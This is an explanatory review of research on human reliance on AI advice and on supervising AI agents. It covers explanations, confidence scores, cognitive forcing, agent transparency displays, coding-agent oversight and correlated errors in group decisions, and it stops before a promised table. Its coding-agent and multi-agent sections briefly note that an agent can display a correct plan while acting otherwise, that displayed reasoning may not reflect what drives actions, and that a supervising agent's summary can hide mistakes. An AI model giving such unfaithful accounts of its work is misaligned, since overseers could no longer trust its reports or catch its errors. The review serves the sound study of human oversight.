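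Overall, people with warnings did significantly better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not significantly better than people who saw only the system's answers. With 25 participants in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) automated the search for a program's weaknesses. They trained one program to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 and a second to predict where the first would go wrong. The second program sorted people into groups, so the screen could show the first program's accuracy "for similar individuals". In an experiment with 272 participants, the first program was right in 32 of 40 cases (80%).

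| What participants saw | Decisions right |
|---|---|
| No AI system | 78.0% |
| Its answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Its answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people significantly improved results over working alone, and the two didn't differ significantly. The improvements were small, at one or two more right answers out of 40, and Behzad and colleagues tested the people without an AI system in a separate batch.

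The researchers had chosen the cases so that four of the classifier's eight mistakes came with a suitably low number and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the answer, participants shown either type of number accepted fewer of the mistakes marked low and more of those marked high, so they evidently used the numbers. A hospital would therefore benefit from displaying such numbers to the extent that they are lower when the classifier is wrong, which it can check on old cases first.

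### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy. The effect of explanations on decisions seems to depend on the task.

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasons or another system's heatmap of the important parts of the image. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the system's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.6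 to 3.8 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved.

Two larger studies compared displays on harder puzzles and on LSAT questions, with 20 students per display. Cohen and colleagues picked questions so that the AI system answered about six in ten correctly. The table separates the AI system's right answers from its wrong ones. To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and find the right one.

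| Task | Display with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

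On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5's reasons helped in both columns. Students who read them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model itself. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. On the visual puzzles, people who saw written reasons made the fewest corrections, although the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance. People working alone solved only a quarter of those puzzles, so many may have doubted an answer without being able to find a better one.

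Several factors could explain the contrast. A student can compare a written argument with the passage it refers to, but has to translate words into shapes to check reasons about a visual puzzle. The model that explained the LSAT questions was also newer than the one that explained the puzzles. Probabilities may have done poorly on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues can't separate these factors because the studies differ in all of them. They also report an identical test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy on the LSAT, which looks like a copying error, so the improvement in corrections is less certain than the improvement in accuracy.

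The expert's reasons came from the 2021 experiment, where they also helped little. Bansal and colleagues had written an argument of at most two sentences for each option, right or wrong. Readers may find it harder to spot the flaw in a short argument written to support an answer than in a model's attempt to work through the question, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Separate advice from photographs and data

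Some AI systems combine different kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results. A designer might show a doctor what the system would conclude from each alone, hoping she will be more careful when the two conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced.

GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical data and from both together. All participants saw the combined advice, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw the separate assessments, and half of each group read the model's written reasons. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined advice was equally accurate whether the separate assessments agreed or conflicted.

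| Cars | Separate assessments | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agree | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflict | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments conflict | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two assessments conflict had almost no effect. People accepted more advice of both kinds when they saw the assessments agree, even though agreement was no sign of accuracy and both assessments came from the same model. In most real systems, agreement probably does go with higher accuracy, so relying on it isn't foolish in general. Participants also never found out which decisions had been right, so they couldn't learn that relying on agreement was a mistake here.

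Written reasons raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. People who saw both the separate assessments and the reasons were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. Acceptance rose by 9.6 points for right advice and 8.4 points for wrong advice. The 5.1-point gain in accuracy is close to the 4.5 points that the formula for pure persuasion predicts from a uniform nine-point rise in acceptance. All four groups would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice.

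### Asking for the person's judgement first

If people agree without thinking, the designer could make agreeing without thinking harder. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. Hospitals already do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons. The researchers tried three ways of slowing people down:

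- People made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to request it.

Compared with showing the advice and reasons straight away, cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have handled better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so cognitive forcing might help a hospital's most diligent doctors more than those who need it most.

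The delay also adds up, since a 30-second wait for each of 20 patients would take ten minutes of a doctor's day. People weigh such effort against what they stand to gain, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer matters more to them. Their review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and reports that common kinds of explanation had no effect. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and the conclusion about each method rests on only a few studies.

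Cognitive forcing is also a remedy only for overreliance on the AI system. Buçinca and colleagues' main hypothesis concerned cases where the system was wrong, which is when a person's own first answer is most valuable. If the ward's doctors tend to ignore good advice, as those in the clinical studies did, making them commit to an answer first may strengthen that tendency.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires people to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. About nine in ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Asking for that answer is a form of cognitive forcing, and these experiments applied it to every participant, so they may underestimate how much people over-rely on advice that is on the screen from the start.

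### The cost of checking an answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed a simpler account, that an explanation helps when a person can use it to verify the answer. In their view, an explanation that only describes how the system reached its answer doesn't make errors easier to find. Mishra and colleagues use this account to interpret their own results.

One can put this in terms of costs. Let *q* be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would catch and correct the error, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *k* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

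*q* × *s* × *L* > *k*

Suppose the classifier is wrong about 10% of patients, a check catches 80% of errors, and a wrong decision is as bad as losing 300 minutes of the doctor's time. A check then saves the equivalent of 24 minutes on average. If going through the record takes her 30 minutes, she is better off accepting the recommendation without checking. If an explanation lets her do an equally good check in ten minutes, it is worth checking every patient.

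A confidence score changes *q* instead. If it identifies a fifth of patients for whom the recommendations have a 30% error rate, and the rate for the rest is 5%, a check saves 72 minutes per patient in the uncertain group and 12 in the other. She should now spend 30 minutes checking the recommendation for each uncertain patient and accept the others. Behaviour descriptions work the same way. Confidence scores help by showing people where to spend their effort, so the claim that a display helps only by making answers easier to check is too strong for them.

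The claim fits much of the evidence on explanations. A reader can test the steps of an LSAT argument against the text. The apartment model's weights gave people more to read but didn't draw their attention to the extra bathrooms. A beer review takes seconds to read in full, so highlighting could save very little time, and someone who stopped at a highlighted sentence might miss a negative ending. Stopping there would lower both *s* and *k* in the formula. If a fluent explanation cut the doctor's chance of catching an error from 80% to 30%, her ten-minute check would save only nine minutes.

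Fok and Weld's account is too easy to apply after the fact. None of these experiments varied the effort of checking on its own, so one could call any explanation that worked "verifiable" and any that failed "unverifiable". A fair test would give people equally persuasive reasons and vary only how long they take to confirm.

Until someone runs that test, designing for quick checks still seems the better choice for the ward. The screen could link each factor in an explanation to its source entry in the patient's record, so the doctor can see within seconds whether "no admissions in the past year" is true. These links would expose errors in the record's entries, but not facts missing from the record.

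## Showing what an AI agent is doing and what it will do next

When the classifier recommends refusing a patient a place, nothing happens until the doctor decides, so she can take ten minutes to check the record. An AI agent may already be acting while a person checks. Suppose a hospital clinic has to close next Thursday, and the hospital asks an agent to move the clinic's 40 appointments under a nurse's supervision. For each patient, the agent finds a new time, cancels the old appointment, books the new one and texts the patient.

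The nurse can't judge this work from a single answer. She needs to know how far the agent has got, and if something is going wrong, she has to step in before it affects patients. She also needs to know what would happen if she stopped the agent. If it has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, stopping it then would leave the patient without an appointment.

On the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an automatic function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, and it played a part in two fatal crashes. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers meant MCAS to work unnoticed. Engineers in some fields call such a system "transparent" because the user sees through it to the task, but human factors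 researchers use the word for a system whose workings people can see. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of *situation awareness* divides a person's knowledge of a changing situation into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what their position implies about their objectives, and judges how likely they are to attack.

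Situation awareness is shorter-lived than a mental model. The nurse may know from experience that the agent does poorly with patients who need an interpreter, but not know that it is handling such a patient now.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) used Endsley's levels to work out what an agent's display should contain. The right-hand column of the table gives invented messages that apply their model to the appointments.

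| Level | What the display contains | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, progress, current state and proposed actions | "Moving 40 appointments. 14 done. Next: move patient 15 to Monday at 9.40" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the limits it is working within | "Using the earliest free time for each patient, in list order. Treating all patients as equally urgent" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain the projection is | "Times within seven days will run out after about patient 31. The rest may wait 12 to 16 days. One clinic hasn't confirmed its hours" |

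If the nurse saw only Level 1, everything would seem to be going well. Level 2 shows her that the agent is ignoring urgency, and she knows that several patients near the end of the list have just left hospital with heart failure. Level 3 shows that the agent, at two minutes per patient, will use up the early times in 34 minutes, so she has that long to act. She can pause it, move the urgent patients to the top of the list and let it continue.

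Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three levels, even though each level builds on the one before in Endsley's theory. Someone with very little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A nurse who sees that the agent is about to text 40 patients the wrong date can stop it and find out why later.

A display can give reasons without words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal for a map of unmanned vehicles in which larger icons mark those that would arrive sooner and fainter icons mark those less suited to the job. An operator can see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle. They suggest showing uncertainty with ranges or graphics, because people misjudge extreme probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from five in 100 to one in 100.

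Chen and colleagues expected the effort of reading extra information to increase the operator's workload. They did not expect the information to always increase trust, since people who learn that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the experiment with the clearest results. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered another as its second choice. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

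The simplest display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the agent's reasoning about factors like speed and the vehicles' capabilities. The fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones, and the last column of the table combines these figures.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right choices overall |
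|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The agent's first choice was right in five of eight missions (62.5%), so the team was right more often than the agent with every display. Participants accepted more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, so persuasion can't explain the improvement. Their decision times and reported workload didn't increase.

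Seeing the agent's reasoning was probably more useful to participants because they had information the agent hadn't taken into account. Someone who had just read an intelligence report could see that the agent's reasons didn't include it, much as the nurse could see that the appointments agent was ignoring heart failure. But participants chose a plan before any action was taken, so the experiment is better evidence about advice than about supervising an agent as it works.

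Other experiments found that more information could cancel out a benefit. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy and an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also gave the time of the fog report, this benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the time had made the situation more ambiguous for the operator, although it should help, since an old report is weaker evidence.

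Bhaskara also reviews an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people watched a simulated robot travel with a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation at obstacles and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People answered the last two questions best when the display included predicted outcomes. When it also showed uncertainty, they did no better than people with less information.

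The table compares these three experiments with two later ones on automated advice.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Decision time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better with reasoning, and wrong advice rejected more often with uncertainty too | No change | No change | Higher with the fullest display than with plans only |
| Wright and colleagues (convoy) | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted with reasoning, but not with the time of the report | No change | No change | No consistent change |
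| Selkowitz and colleagues | Better answers about the robot with predicted outcomes | Not measured | No change | Higher with predicted outcomes, but not with uncertainty too |
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected | Faster | Lower | No change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Better | Faster | Lower | Higher |

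The disagreement about wrong advice matters most for safety. Mercado and colleagues found their largest improvement when the advice was wrong, while *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no improvement in that case. The same paper attributes its participants' faster decisions and lower workload to its use of icons and graphics, since earlier displays had mostly used text. This explanation would also fit another experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which people with more text and charts to read spent longer at each checkpoint on a route.

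As with cognitive forcing, people may dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another display for managing unmanned vehicles. People performed better when the display showed uncertainty, but they seemed to find it less usable. A hospital that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred might therefore pick the less helpful one.

Reviews of multiple experiments are fairly positive. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. People also depended on the automation more, which is good only to the extent that the automation is right. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them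 military. They call the effects promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, but don't extend this conclusion to people who only monitor it.

Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to treat Chen and colleagues' model as validated, partly because researchers have interpreted its levels differently. Mercado and colleagues, for example, added uncertainty right after reasoning, while Selkowitz and colleagues added predicted outcomes before uncertainty. The experiments are therefore good evidence that showing an agent's reasons can help a supervisor, but much weaker evidence about how much else to display.

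### A test in nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency under more realistic conditions. In three experiments, licensed crews operated a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, displays showed what automatic devices such as controllers and protection systems were doing in individual parts of the plant, which improved the crews' performance.

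In the other experiment, an automated system took control of the plant and carried out written procedures, while separate displays showed its activity. Skraaning and Jamieson didn't find the same benefits, and they caution against assuming that what works for a single device will work for an agent. The result matters for the hospital because moving 40 appointments is more like carrying out a procedure than controlling a valve.

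The procedure system did more of the crew's work than the individual devices did, and it also had its own displays, so either difference could explain the result. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that the effects of transparency varied with how well designers had built the information into the displays people already used. If the separate displays were the problem in the control room, the hospital could avoid it by showing the agent's progress in the appointment calendar, where the nurse would already be looking.

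### How programmers supervise coding agents

Office and coding agents now do many kinds of work that the older experiments didn't cover. To find out how people supervise them, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
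- *Co-planning* means agreeing on an approach with the agent before it starts. Developers drafted plans with it, divided the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and pausing or stopping it if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result, by reading the changes or running tests.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, which is when a display built on Chen and colleagues' model would seem most useful. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. The developers noticed trouble mainly from rough signs, such as an agent taking unusually long.

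They also couldn't always fix the problems they noticed. One developer found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. In coactive design, this would be a failure of directability, and a better view of what the agent was doing wouldn't solve it. With the appointments, starting again could be worse than continuing, because some patients would already have received a text with their new date.

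Developers put much more effort into planning, but several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. If the agreed plan is to book each new appointment before cancelling the old one, an agent can do this in the wrong order and still display the correct plan. The nurse would have to check the calendar to discover the mistake. Some developers also accepted code because it passed its tests, which is reasonable only if the tests cover everything that matters. When developers knew little about a programming tool, they often simply trusted the agent, which is understandable but risky because that is where they are least able to spot a mistake.

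A language model's displayed reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft, which develops coding agents, call such reasoning "inherently unreliable". This makes it risky to apply the vehicle experiment's results to today's agents, because Bhaskara notes that the information supporting that agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when it recommended the wrong plan.

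These agents' next steps are also harder to predict. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent may choose and revise its steps as it works, so nobody can fully specify its path at the start. The Level 3 message about patient 31 is useful only while the agent keeps booking in list order. If the agent changes its method halfway through, the display should replace the old prediction and show the nurse that the plan has changed.

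Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced with agents. The interviews are also more than a year old, and people who give agents longer tasks may watch them more closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how often developers approved or interrupted an agent's actions, and such rates would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the bad requests the developers refused. A developer who approves 98% of requests may be checking carefully, if 98% of them are sound, or may be approving everything except the occasional request that looks odd.

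### Supervising several agents

Suppose the hospital gives the nurse more agents to supervise. A rough limit follows from how long each one can work without her. If an agent works for *n* minutes between checks and each check takes *c* minutes, the most agents she can supervise is

(*n* + *c*) ÷ *c*

If each agent works for 20 minutes between checks and each check takes five minutes, a person who does nothing else can supervise five agents. If she also needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, a check takes eight minutes and she can supervise only three. A clear summary of each agent's goal and progress could save most of those three minutes, so the simplest part of the display may be the most valuable when there are many agents.

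Even these limits are optimistic, because agents don't need help at regular intervals. If two run into trouble at once, one has to wait or carry on unsupervised. With five agents, she also watches each one for only five minutes in every 25, so if an agent does something harmful at a random moment, there is a one in five chance that she will be watching it.

Better agents don't necessarily solve this problem. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, people become less likely to notice critical information and less able to step in. A hospital might also respond to greater reliability by giving the nurse ten agents instead of five, leaving her half as much time for each.

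Making agents stop before actions that are hard to undo is therefore safer than counting on the nurse to see them in time. Lindley and colleagues recommend building checkpoints into long jobs at key moments. For the appointments, a sensible moment is before the agent cancels anything or sends any messages. Approving the changes for all 40 patients separately, at 30 seconds each, would take the nurse 20 minutes. Approving the whole list at once might take five minutes, but she would be more likely to miss a mistake in the middle. The agent could instead ask her about the patients with heart failure individually and put the rest in a list.

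Predictions can also help her decide which agent to check next. A screen that sorts her agents by how soon each will take an irreversible action would be more useful than one that sorts them by name. An agent that will text patients in four minutes should come before one that will spend the next half hour reading files, even if the second has been running longer.

Another way to reduce the load is to put one agent in charge of the others. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* describes an arrangement in which a person controls many vehicles through a single agent, and participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way. The person then follows one plan instead of many machines. But if the agent in charge misunderstands the job, it can pass the mistake to all the others, and its summary may not reveal the problem. The nurse would still need to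 be able to see what each agent is doing and stop it without going through the agent in charge.

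## Several people deciding with the same AI advice

When several people take advice from the same AI, they may all repeat its mistakes. The advice can therefore make the group less accurate even when it makes each person more accurate.

Suppose the doctor, the nurse and the consultant each judge whether a patient will be readmitted, and the majority decides. Each is right for 75% of patients, and their errors are independent. The vote is right when all three are right (0.75³ = 42.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%), so it is right 84.4% of the time.

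Now all three see advice from a classifier that is right 80% of the time. For each patient, each of them copies the classifier with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If that probability is 0.5, each member is right 87.5% of the time when the classifier is right and 37.5% when it is wrong. The majority is then right 95.7% of the time in the first case and 31.6% in the second, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95.7 + 0.2 × 31.6 = 82.9%.

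| Chance of copying | Each member right | Majority right | Majority right if errors had stayed independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 76.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 89.6% |

If doctors copy the classifier's advice occasionally, their group vote improves slightly. If they copy it more often, each doctor keeps getting more accurate, but the vote gets worse because they increasingly make mistakes on the same patients. A hospital that tested the classifier with one doctor at a time would see only the individual improvement.

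The result depends on the assumptions. If the three made identical mistakes, voting would add nothing, and copying the classifier would raise their accuracy from 75% to 80%. If the classifier were right more than 84.4% of the time, always copying it would beat the unaided vote, so the hospital should compare the classifier with the group's vote rather than with individual members. Copying also does less harm when people are selective. If each member copied 60% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice, they would still copy half of all advice, but the vote would be right 92.8% of the time. If the consultant alone decides, only her own accuracy matters.

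### How much people and AI systems fail together

People's errors overlap even without AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, compared the accuracy of participants' combined judgements with the accuracy expected if their errors were independent.

| Participants | Average individual | Combined | Combined, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
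| AI help on the first 15 cases | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| AI help during training | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

These figures are for cases 16 to 30, which the second group did without AI, so its results reflect learning rather than copying. The paper concludes that early help on real cases kept people's errors more varied, since that group fell only 2.6 points short of the figure expected if errors were independent. But people in that group also made fewer errors, and their combined errors were 62% above the number expected from independence, compared with 42% in the group that never had AI.

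AI systems overlap more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them leaves this fraction of a single forecast's squared error:

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

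The fraction is 85% for three models at 0.77 and 47% for three people at 0.2. A ward that consulted all three models would therefore gain little from the second and third. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, so better models may not solve this problem.

Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably also lowered the majority's accuracy.

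People who forget this overlap count the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. Suppose all three members tell a hospital manager that a patient will return. The manager hears three opinions whether the members judged independently or all copied the classifier. If they judged independently and each is right 75% of the time, the odds that they are right are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If they all copied the classifier, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

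*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out the cost for one person who combines her own evidence with an AI system's. Each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by its average squared error. Let *T* be the total precision of her prior knowledge, her evidence and the AI system's, let τ be the AI system's precision, and let λ measure the overlap, with 0 meaning none. If she treats the evidence as independent, her average squared error is

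1 ÷ *T* + 2λτ ÷ *T*²

If all three precisions are 1, her error without the AI system is 0.50. With it, her error falls to 0.33 if nothing overlaps. If λ is 0.8, her error rises to 0.51, so she would do slightly better to ignore the advice.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that people who double-count the information they share with an AI system can become less accurate when the system becomes more capable. Trusting the system too little can partly compensate for double-counting, so a hospital that raised its doctors' trust without telling them about the overlap could make their decisions worse. In the data Bennouna analysed, AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI system's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

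### Groups and individuals with the same risk score

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how real groups use shared advice. They asked 326 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three worked alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American states have used. After practice cases with feedback, each person or group decided six cases without feedback.

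| Measure | Individuals | Groups | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | No |
| Reliance: agreed with the tool | 60% | 73% | Yes |
| Over-reliance: agreed when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | Yes |
| Under-reliance: disagreed when it was right | 37% | 24% | Yes |
| Confidence after rightly overruling it (out of 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 | Yes, but not in other situations |
| Understanding: correlation between the factors people thought influenced the tool and those that did | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
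| Fairness: accuracy on Black defendants minus accuracy on White defendants | −14.0 points | −1.8 points | Yes, but not on six other fairness measures |
| Accountability: credit given to the tool for right decisions, where 1 is an equal share | 0.89 | 0.96 | Yes, but no difference in blame for wrong ones |

The groups accepted more of the tool's advice, both correct and incorrect. The tool was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Everyone's understanding scores were close to zero, which suggests that members couldn't learn from discussion what none of them knew.

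The task also gave groups little room to do well. Three independent people who were each right 55.3% of the time would be right only 57.9% of the time by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved. The experiment shows that discussion doesn't safeguard a group against bad advice, but it can't show whether the advice made groups less accurate than they would have been without it, because no group worked without the tool.

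Judging from the chat logs, this may be because of how groups used the tool's prediction. In many groups the first message was about the prediction, so discussion started there. Some members cited it to support their own view, and others used it to settle disputes, as in "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Groups whose members had reasoned differently about earlier cases relied on the tool less, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

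### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view to make a group examine it. People in this role often argue unconvincingly and may worry about their standing in the group, but a language model need not have either problem. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested language models in the role with 350 people in 120 groups.

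Participants first predicted privately whether a defendant would reoffend. They then saw an AI system's prediction, discussed the case and predicted again, with the majority deciding the group's answer. The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of the AI system's training data so that it would predict poorly for them. A devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, opposed either the AI system's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either raised three criticisms at the start of the discussion or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout checked each message and replied only to those that argued for the view it was meant to oppose.

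Of the four versions, only the one that joined the discussion and argued against the AI system significantly raised accuracy over groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance of at least one such result by luck is nearly one in five. No version significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, and the gain came mainly from ordinary cases rather than from the defendants on whom the AI system was weakest. This devil's advocate had the AI system's predictions but no information about what was missing from the system's training data.

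The benefit is therefore uncertain, while the drawbacks are clearer. Groups with this version talked much longer, rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 without a devil's advocate) and had the lowest opinion of their own performance. Participants also grew tired of the devil's advocate repeating its arguments. A newer model would probably argue better, but a hospital should first tell it about the classifier's known weaknesses, so that it objects when there is reason to.

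### A facilitator without an answer

A language model can also help a group without recommending anything. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a "hidden profile" task, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. All members saw four of each candidate's attributes, and each member privately saw two more. Each member's information made a different candidate look best.

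After each message in the discussion, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, it sent the highest-scoring message. GPT-5 wasn't told which candidate was best. In some groups it wrote to the whole group, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
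|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 groups | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both arrangements raised the success rate from 32.6% to 56.5%. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore come from helping members agree rather than find the right answer. Only the shared facilitator significantly increased how many private facts members revealed.

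*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, found less benefit. It assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that chose a city for a sporting event, some with GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got quiet members to take part more and increased the information people shared, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decision. The later experiment used a newer model, smaller groups and a different task, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

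### When several AI systems advise

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied the reverse, one person with several AI advisers. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw advice and reasons from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Each system was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

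Having three AI advisers instead of one raised accuracy on the income task from 70.6% to 73.7%. It also helped on the dating task, but not significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers did no better than one on any task. The table shows how often people switched to the AI majority's answer when their first answer differed from it. The last column is a calculation of how often the majority would be right if the systems' errors were independent.

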